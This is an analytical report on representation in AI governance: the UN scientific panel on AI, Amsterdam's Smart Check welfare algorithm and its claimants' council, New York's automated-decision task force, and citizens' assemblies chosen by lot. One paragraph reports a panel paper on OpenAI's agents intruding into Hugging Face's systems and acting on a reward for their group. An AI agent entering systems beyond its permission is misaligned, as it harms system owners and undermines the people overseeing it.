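The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained of the "non-transparent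 way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The charge of overreach is weak, because a panel that can't make recommendations takes no authority from anyone. Six months earlier, the United States had also let the Assembly create the panel without a vote. At that meeting it insisted on a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

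The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria, and three of its agencies and offices reviewed the candidates, but the resolution didn't require anyone to explain why these 40 were better than the other 2,560 or so.

As for authoritarian influence, two Chinese members and one Russian can't outvote 37 colleagues, though individual members may still have awkward ties to governments. Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, a manager at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine couldn't reject him alone. Experts from democracies have official ties too. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy.

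### Should governments choose the experts?

The panel's independence from governments was contentious from the start. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose role in guiding the panel's administration. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations but can choose other people.

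The developing countries had a reasonable case. Senegal's government has at least some claim to speak for the country, unlike a UN official who picks a Senegalese scientist. A ministry may also know a good candidate who would never see an open call.

But governments also have reasons to keep good candidates out. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Philippine government was "no longer trying to jail me". If it had still been trying, it would have been very unlikely to nominate her.

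Governments have much more control over the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They help choose its questions and review its drafts, and they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Each full assessment takes six or seven years.

The AI panel wrote in its report that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". It also put the US share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75%. If governments had to approve the report line by line, an American delegate might accept the figure but hold up the sentence about concentration until the other governments agreed to weaken it. However, a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later.

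The AI panel needs nobody's approval, and its members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, according to Ressa at the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Bengio argued there that facts and preferences should stay separate because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", and mentioned the wrangling over the climate summary. The separation can't be complete, since scientists make value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough, but it stops a government from deleting a finding it dislikes.

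Line-by-line approval would give Malawi's delegate the same right to object as the American one, but a delegation of two can't follow several negotiations at once, while a large one can. It would also delay the report. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, so a report that took six years would describe systems nobody used any more. The panel could instead publish a draft and let every government comment on it, without giving any of them the power to change it.

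### Ties to companies and donors

Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But four members work mainly for American ones: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the panel can protect its experts from industry influence with these members on it.

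The four count towards regional balance as an Ethiopian, a Frenchwoman, a German and an Italian, so Africa's eight members include the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The limit of two people per affiliation stops any one company from dominating, but nothing limits how many seats companies hold in total. The EU's Scientific Panel, by contrast, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider.

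At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the EU asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice. Ressa replied that members update their disclosures continually and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents.

Outsiders can't check how well this works. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel's report contained no declarations of members' interests. They want the panel to publish these in full, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and to set up a committee with rules on recusal. A reader can't tell whether someone from a company that sells cloud computing helped write the passage on countries' dependence on foreign clouds.

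The panel's money comes from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. The report acknowledges their support but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a panel that warns about concentrated power. They propose pooling contributions so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has also received Omidyar money. In the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) makes a more serious allegation, that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This would need corroboration before anyone relied on it.

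Companies have other ways to reach the UN. In July 2026 its telecommunications agency was due to convene a separate AI commission, with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan president Paul Kagame as co-chairs. Common Dreams reported that Amazon's chief executive would be a member.

### Did the members shape the report?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones and thinks the panel's make-up affected the definition. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored "designed" in its AI Act. The panel wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and its definition omits designers and objectives.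 Salvaggio argues that this omission hides the people responsible, and links it to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers didn't expect.

It seems unfair to blame the panel's members for all of this, because the OECD had removed humans from its definition of AI three years earlier. The panel can also be partly defended by what it wrote elsewhere in the report, where, as Salvaggio acknowledges, it identified design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article appeared, Bengio said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". A definition of AI also doesn't have to settle who is responsible for it. If a country copied the panel's wording into a law on automated lending, another clause could still make the lender liable for its software's mistakes.

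In September the panel published its first short paper on a single subject, an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The members wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" did not imply humanlike minds, and that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the panel then ignored its own caution, for example by writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group. They wanted more attention to OpenAI's legal liability.

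The choice of subjects is better evidence of the members' influence than the wording. Four of the July report's eight main themes are close to what developing countries had asked for: the concentration of AI in a few firms, its uneven coverage of languages, countries' capacity to influence its development, and the local conditions that make it useful. Two others, on the loss of a shared reality and on human rights including children's, match the work of Ressa and Sonia Livingstone, a British expert on children's rights. The September paper was on Bengio's subject. Ressa also told the Assembly that members from the global South had pressed the panel to look for AI's opportunities.

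This is suggestive, but a different 40 people would probably have covered many of the same topics, since the Hugging Face incident was major news and governments had asked about the gap between countries. Tucker and colleagues instead think the July report gives too much space to the most advanced AI and too little to existing inequality. They ask the panel to explain how it ranks its subjects, which would help settle the matter.

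The report doesn't show where members disagreed. Any member could have recorded a dissent before publication, and none did, but the report carries a notice that members needn't endorse every point. Suppose 30 members thought a claim well supported and ten, mostly from poorer countries, thought it untrue where they lived. Leaving the claim out would hide the dispute from readers, while including it might lead them to assume that everyone agreed. The climate panel attaches a level of confidence to its main findings, and the AI panel could do the same.

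A balanced membership also can't make up for research that nobody has done. The panel may only review existing studies, and it reported that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. For example, it contrasted a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with almost no effect in Denmark. If call centres in Kampala stopped hiring, a Ugandan member might know about it, but without a study to cite, they could do little more than ask the panel to list the subject as a gap in the evidence.

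### Does an expert represent a country?

Officially, no member of the panel represents anyone, and each has promised not to take instructions from a government or any other source. In Pitkin's terms, the people of Uganda haven't authorised the Ugandan member to act for them and can't hold her to account. The 40 members come from 37 countries, so 156 countries don't even have a citizen on the panel.

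Governments don't always treat the members this way. Poland's delegate told the Assembly that Poland was "happy and proud" to have a citizen on the panel. Brazil's delegate praised Teresa Ludermir for embodying the approach to AI that Brazil had long advocated. A member who hears such praise may feel some pressure to live up to it.

Nationality is also only a rough guide to what a person knows. Four of the eight African members work mainly at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. Alvitta Ottley, the only member from the Caribbean, teaches in St. Louis. Táíwò's objection about who gets into the room applies to these members too. But working abroad also has an advantage, because a scientist paid by Princeton can criticise the government at home more safely than one whose laboratory depends on that government.

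Members can still contribute knowledge that the panel would otherwise lack. The United Nations report notes that safeguards against misuse may not fit local conditions, such as when an AI-powered scam in East Africa uses mobile money and local languages. Someone who has lived there is more likely to think of that than someone who has never used mobile money. Regional balance is therefore much easier to defend as a way to help the panel notice such problems than as a sign that the countries concerned have agreed to anything.

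Governments are supposed to reach agreement at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report. Every country can attend, but the meeting lasts two days at most. If all 193 delegations spoke for three minutes each, the speeches alone would take almost ten hours. Some of those governments also don't represent their own people very well.

### Who signed the letters of 2026

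People outside governments also tried to influence how countries govern AI. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from the second half of 2026. One came mainly from the "global majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America, who make up most of the world's population.

| Letter | Published | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies |
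| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mainly from the global majority |

All four called for independent oversight, and few people signed more than one. The employees and the human rights group both blamed competition for the speed of AI development. The employees asked the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. The human rights group was more worried that AI would deepen existing inequalities and outpace countries' capacity to regulate it. Pielemeier has a stake in the comparison because his organisation helps run the project behind the human rights letter.

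The employees' letter has more than 16 times as many names, but this doesn't mean that 16 times as many people agree with it. Signatures are much easier to collect inside a few large companies than across dozens of countries, and some of the 84 signatories are organisations, which may each have many members.

The more important difference is that the employees wrote to the one government with direct legal power over most of the leading companies. The human rights group had no such government to write to and addressed everyone involved in AI. Even if a Kenyan group fully persuaded its own government, that government would still have to persuade Washington.

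## What happens when affected people are given seats?

People have little say over the AI systems that affect them, partly because of their distance from Washington, but also because even developers and public offices in their own cities rarely ask for their views.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official guidance with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the UN and the OECD. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share decision-making power more evenly. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking mostly about one system each, and interviewed ten of them.

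Of the developers surveyed, 58% had involved typical end-users. Only 11% had involved non-users affected by their system, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. At least about two-thirds of the developers who said their system affected non-users had therefore not involved any.

The outsiders who took part usually tried a prototype or tested how easy the system was to use, after others had decided its purpose. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. One interviewee had told managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that the managers were worried only about the company's reputation.

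Kallina and colleagues infer that commercial interests largely determine who takes part. In the benefits office, for example, a company that sells fraud-detection software has good reason to watch caseworkers use it, because the company might lose the contract if they are unhappy. Claimants neither buy nor use the software, so the company has no commercial reason to meet them.

The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. The recruitment company Prolific supplied 99 of the 130 respondents, and the rest came from the researchers' online networks. Most respondents were men, and most lived in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who favour it, in which case the true figures would be lower. Respondents also judged for themselves whom their system affected, so a developer who had never thought about non-users wouldn't have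 reported any.

In the survey, developers seemed no more likely to involve non-users when they expected the system to affect those people. But only about 14 respondents had involved any non-users, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. It also didn't measure whether involving people made the systems better. A few cases in which affected people or their advocates had formal seats give some idea of whether involvement helps.

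### Amsterdam's Participation Council

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes, and they find nothing wrong with more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations.

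The city already had a 15-seat Participation Council for welfare policy, with strong rules for an advisory body. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) reserved at least a third of the seats for individual claimants and the rest for candidates from claimants' organisations. The council nominated its own new members, and the city executive appointed them. The council could give advice without being asked, and the city had to inform it in good time, weigh its advice and make sure that no claimant suffered for serving on it.

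City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The members distrusted it, but they persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022, after two more meetings, they called for an end to the experiment and stopped taking part. They argued that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

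The 3% figure is a weaker argument than it sounds, because fraud is just as rare when caseworkers choose whom to investigate, and a more accurate program would have spared some honest applicants an investigation. But the members had good reason to doubt that this program would be more accurate.

The city went ahead and tested its first model on recent applications. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. "Wrongly flagged" means the model picked out an application that needed no investigation.

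| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse by the fourth, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Claimants are well placed to discuss that kind of value judgement, but their council had already withdrawn.

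Staff then changed how much weight the program gave to past cases from different nationalities, and the gap almost vanished in tests. But in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, the program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the earlier bias. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The program led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because of the bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

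The pilot went ahead despite the claimants' objection, and the city's own test results ended it. The objection may have made it harder to continue after those results, since Groot Wassink expected justified criticism, but there is no way to tell how much it mattered.

Withdrawing probably had a downside too. When staff corrected the model for nationality, they didn't check how it treated parents. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction widened the gap. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If van der Vliet or her colleagues had still been at the meetings, one of them might well have asked about parents.

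The council also had little influence over which problem the city tried to solve. Its members were more worried about the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory.

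In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check or suggest retaliation, but the rule that protected individual claimants from reprisals did not cover the council.

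A year later the city set up a replacement council with six to 12 members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the members and the chair. City staff give the new council more help, such as explaining policy and drafting its advice. Former members of the old council can't join, because the city wanted to give other people a turn. That is reasonable, but it also excludes the members who learned from the dispute over Smart Check.

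### New York's missing list

New York's task force on automated decisions began as a substitute for a stronger rule. In 2017 James Vacca, a member of the City Council, proposed that the city publish the source code of its algorithms. According to InfoQ (2018), technology companies objected that they might have to reveal proprietary information, and some policy experts warned that people could use the code to cheat the benefits system. The Council dropped the requirement and instead created the task force to study the subject.

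Advocates sent the mayor recommendations on whom to appoint to New York City's task force on automated decision systems (Brennan Center, *NYC Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, 2018). The members came from city government and outside organisations and served as volunteers for 18 months (PoliticsNY, *Governing by Algorithms*, 2019). They were supposed to consider systems such as the one that assesses risks to children.

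New York City never gave its task force a list of the systems the city used. Members confirmed at a public forum in April 2019 that they still didn't have one, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a campaign group. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reports that agencies wouldn't supply even a basic list. Meredith Whittaker, a former member, accused the city of stonewalling. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, she said that the final report could have been written without a task force.

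The reasons for keeping source code secret don't justify withholding a list of programs, because knowing a program's name and which agency uses it would help nobody cheat. "Automated decision system" was hard to define, since even a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by income might count as one. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that the task force found no quick answer to what the term should cover. But each agency could have started by naming the five programs that affected the most people, and the members could have debated borderline cases such as spreadsheets later.

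The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described its recommendations as advisory, and the law didn't require any agency to follow them. The city then created the post of algorithms officer. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) pointed out that even this officer had no guarantee of getting a full list, and that the city had not yet set a budget for the job. Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), an unofficial "shadow report" on the process, called the new post an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov.

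The ethics committee at West Midlands Police, described earlier, avoids New York's problem because it considers the data laboratory's projects one at a time. It can't block a project, but it publishes its advice. If the police ignore a warning about a program that scores offenders, a defence lawyer or local reporter can read it and ask why. Publication can therefore help affected people even when none of them is on the committee.

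### Participation as a cover for decisions already made

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, ranked kinds of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only try to manage people's opinions or behaviour. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people may hear and be heard but can't make anyone act. They share or hold the power to decide only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

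Under what Arnstein called placation, people can advise but officials keep the right to decide. Her example was a board with a few hand-picked poor members whom everyone else could outvote. Amsterdam's council also fits, even though claimants held all the seats, as do New York's task force and the West Midlands committee.

More recent critics apply the argument to AI. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned about "participation washing", in which an organisation presents people's involvement as proof that a system is fair without giving them real influence. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned that organisations can co-opt participation, and asked who is supposed to benefit from it. People who help improve a company's product without pay may receive only a mention in its publicity.

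The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as a model of public involvement and thanks the Participation Council for its "valuable input". It mentions that the city eventually dropped the program, but not that the council had asked it to. A reader would probably assume that the claimants had supported the program.

If the members had refused to attend any meetings, Amsterdam couldn't have thanked them for their input, but its program might also have scored people by age. Members of a weak body can correct a system's details and put objections on record for journalists and politicians to use later. In New York, members who complained in public about the missing list showed how little the city was willing to disclose. These gains are modest, and there is even less evidence that seats on a weak body delay harm, since Amsterdam ran its pilot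 despite the council's objection.

Arnstein's ladder also doesn't account for access to information. Even if New York's task force had been able to ban any program it considered harmful, it wouldn't have known which programs to examine. More power would have helped only if the members had also had a right to see a list of the programs.

### What makes a seat useful

Six conditions recur in these cases, and neither Amsterdam nor New York met all of them.

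| Condition | Amsterdam | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Early entry | About two years after design began | After agencies had started using the systems |
| Access to documents | A right to timely information | No list of systems |
| Pay | Expenses | Volunteers |
| Independent advice | A training budget and a secretary from the city's staff | Experts among the members, but little for them to examine |
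| Enough seats | All 15 for claimants and their organisations | Shared with city officials |
| Duty to answer | The city had to weigh the advice | No duty to follow the recommendations |

Joining early matters most when members doubt that the system should exist. By autumn 2021 Amsterdam's staff had spent two years on a program to catch errors, and the council could do little more than argue about its variables. In 2019 members could have suggested a different project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

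Public registers of algorithms are a poor substitute for access to documents. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), eight people from a Dutch city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices mapped how a welfare program worked. They helped identify hazards that the city's register alone did not reveal, such as wrongly denied benefits and obstacles to contesting a decision. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, still lists more equal treatment among the program's advantages. It marks the program as out of use but gives none of the pilot's results.

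Paying claimants is harder than paying professors, because a proper fee might reduce the claimants' benefits. A public office may therefore need to exempt the fee from its income rules. Covering only bus fares and childcare would still exclude anyone who loses a day's wages by attending.

Members also need a technical adviser who doesn't work for the organisation under review. In a letter to city officials, de Zwart warned that correcting Smart Check for nationality could still leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. An adviser to the Participation Council could have given its members the same warning and helped them use it to ask about parents. Amsterdam's new council gets more help, but city staff explaining the city's own program may not notice its weaknesses or want to point them out.

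Giving affected people several seats on a board prevents the isolation of a lone member, discussed earlier, but the whole board can still be isolated. All fifteen claimants on Amsterdam's council opposed Smart Check, according to van der Vliet. The city had also consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved. The claimants' opposition therefore counted as one objection against three approvals, although the three approving bodies would never face a wrongful investigation.

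The duty to answer may be the easiest condition to meet. Amsterdam had to weigh the council's advice, but the ordinance didn't require a written reply. Elected members of the city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start and a year after the claimants' letter. If a formal objection had automatically gone to them for a vote, they would have had a year to consider it.

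Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that the whole Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. If so, a veto would have ended the project however well it performed. With a compulsory vote, elected politicians could still overrule the claimants, but they would have to do it openly and give their reasons.

Mushkani's 2026 proposal for AI in public spaces, such as software that scores how accessible streets are, would meet several of these conditions. Residents would take part throughout, from defining the problem to maintaining the finished system. Groups called "deliberative cells" would oversee the systems, and contracts with suppliers would guarantee access for audits. The city would record disagreements between residents instead of reducing them to an average score.

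Mushkani also wants cities to reapprove their systems periodically. Amsterdam's rules had no such requirement for Smart Check. Under such a rule, residents who had unsuccessfully opposed the program could return with evidence of what it had done, and the city would have to justify keeping it.

The main difficulty is the amount of work. Mushkani spent two years working with 30 community organisations to build one set of images and ratings in Montréal, and permanent oversight would take longer. Those studies also tested ways to collect residents' judgements, not whether the proposed oversight would work. The right to see test results would matter even more for a benefits program than it does for streets, because residents can judge a picture of a street by looking at it, while claimants can't tell from visiting a benefits office that its program is wrongly flagging parents.

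## Should board members be drawn by lot?

Whoever appoints claimants to a board, as Amsterdam's executive did, can favour people who are unlikely to cause trouble. A lottery takes most of that power away. The ancient Athenians filled many public offices by lot, but modern governments mostly use lotteries for citizens' assemblies, temporary groups of ordinary people who study a subject, discuss it and recommend what to do. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to changes in the constitution, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes.

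### From the letter to the recommendations

Belgium's government convened 60 people to discuss AI in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes how the government chose them.

The organisers sent 16,200 invitations to a random sample of residents. Half went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. Politicians, party employees and serving diplomats couldn't take part. Of those invited, 1,170 people (7.2%) volunteered. The organisers then selected 60 of them to fit quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region, language and socioeconomic situation.

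The members met for three weekends. They tried out AI applications, questioned experts, discussed the subject in small groups and drafted a text. On the last day they voted on each part of it.

Such quotas aren't always meant to copy the population. The Belgian organisers wanted a third of the members to be aged 16 to 25, partly to make up for children under 16, who have no say in politics.

### Quotas and equal chances

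Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a 20-seat board, and 700 of them have degrees. A simple draw would give everyone a 2% chance and fill about 14 seats with graduates. If most of the population has no degree, the board might reserve 12 seats for people without one. Each of the 300 volunteers without degrees would then have a 4% chance, and each of the 700 graduates would have about a 1.1% chance of getting one of the other eight seats.

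When the volunteers are unrepresentative of the population, organisers can't both treat them all equally and select a board that resembles the population. The quota also gives graduates a reason to lie, because hiding a degree raises their chance of selection from 1.1% to 4%. Organisers would struggle to prove that somebody has a degree they never mentioned.

Meeting a single quota takes only two separate draws. Meeting several at once is harder because each person counts towards all of them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) credits Bailey Flanigan and colleagues with an algorithm for this task, published in 2021. The algorithm looks for panels that meet every quota and sets the odds of drawing each one. It sets these odds so that the volunteer least likely to be picked has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.

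In a small example, a two-seat panel needs one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over 40. The volunteers are two younger women, two older men, one older woman and one younger man. Only five pairs meet both quotas. Either younger woman can sit with either older man, which makes four pairs, and the older woman can sit with the younger man.

| Volunteer | Chance if all five pairs are equally likely | Chance under the algorithm |
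|---|---|---|
| Each younger woman | 40% | 33% |
| Each older man | 40% | 33% |
| The older woman | 20% | 33% |
| The younger man | 20% | 33% |

The algorithm makes everyone's chance equal by giving the fifth pair a one-in-three chance of being drawn and each of the other pairs a one-in-six chance. It couldn't do the same for the graduates, because the quota fixes how many seats they get.

Researchers have since disagreed about how to set the odds of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that the original rule prevents very low chances. A rival rule that limits the highest chances often leaves many volunteers with no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* instead proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, which in this example would give all five pairs equal odds. Organisers would get the same result by drawing groups at random until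 one met the quotas. That method is easy to explain to the public, but here it makes two people half as likely to get a seat as the other four.

Any of these rules leaves an organiser much less room for favouritism than ordinary appointment does, as long as the organiser commits to the rule and the quotas before seeing the names.

### A lottery for ethics boards

In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies* (2023), Conti and Seele proposed filling AI ethics boards through "qualified informed lotteries". Their two-step model combines selection by lot with deliberation that includes stakeholders, as in citizens' assemblies. They want it to reduce lobbying and industry influence, stop organisations from using boards for show, and give the public a larger role in decisions. They argue that earlier remedies relied too much on experts and top-down control.

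A lottery could help with the first of these problems even if everyone in the draw were an expert. Suppose a company has 30 suitable candidates for a seven-seat board, six of them critics of the company. If the company picks the members, it can leave out all six. A fair draw would seat at least one critic 83% of the time.

Whoever decides which candidates qualify can still influence the result of a lottery. If a company admits only people with ten years' experience in the software industry, even an honest draw will produce a board of industry veterans. An outside body should therefore set the qualifications, or the company should have to justify them publicly. A lottery also doesn't prevent a company from controlling the board in other ways, such as keeping a product off its agenda or ignoring its advice.

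### What assemblies on AI have recommended

The clearest examples so far are Belgium's panel and a Swiss assembly held in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes the Swiss assembly. EPFL is a federal technology university in Lausanne.

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Foreign ministry | University AI centre |
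| People invited | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 1,170 | 177 |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |
| What the organiser promised | To pass the work to politicians | To publicise the proposals and look for ways to use them |

The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years. The members wrote that AI should help workers without replacing them, that decisions about AI should take its environmental harm into account, and that a few companies held too much power. They also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as high-risk under the AI Act.

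That request came too late, because the EU's institutions had agreed on the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers had hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 instead, and members presented a "vision" with few specific demands. According to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), politicians and companies heard the results at an event on 25 May. A general vision is easy to welcome, but nobody can say afterwards whether a government has followed it.

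The Swiss members made more specific proposals: a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. But no government had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to its proposals.

In autumn 2026 about 65 Brussels residents were due to discuss responsible digital technology, a subject that overlaps with AI, and advise the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, was a political rally despite its name. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended and that Senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI. The host, the Future of Life Institute,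 calls it a "gathering", and neither account mentions a lottery. Attendance at such a rally is weak evidence of what a random sample of Americans would think.

Other assemblies are still only proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a similar recommendation for a permanent assembly in Britain. Such an assembly would be closer to an oversight board, since it could return to a subject when the technology changed.

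The most ambitious plan is for a global assembly independent of AI companies and governments. Landemore (2026) argues for it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang. Each company and country might prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but only if it trusts the others to slow down too. Landemore and Tang think this trust requires outside checks on the companies and a witness whom all sides believe.

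It is unclear whether governments would believe a global assembly drawn by lot. If its 1,000 members matched the world's population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States. American officials who already object to a UN panel of scientists would probably object to the assembly too, and some Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their government. The assembly would also depend on other people to find out what AI companies were doing.

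### Who says yes to the letter?

Most people who receive an invitation ignore it, and those who accept differ from those who don't. The Swiss organisers measured part of this difference by sending a survey with their invitations.

| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves at 8 to 10 on a scale from left (0) to right (10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

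The draw overcorrected the imbalance in education but only partly corrected the one in politics. Only about a tenth of the people invited answered the survey, so the true gaps may be larger. The organisers thought the technical subject had discouraged some people who didn't feel familiar with AI.

Belgium's efforts to attract less educated people also fell short. Ten of the 60 members had left education before upper secondary school, compared with a target of about 13.

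Quotas can't correct for a difference nobody measures. The Swiss members voted regularly and were unusually engaged in public life. A cleaner who volunteers to spend four days discussing AI may think quite differently from one who throws the invitation away, although both would count toward the same quota.

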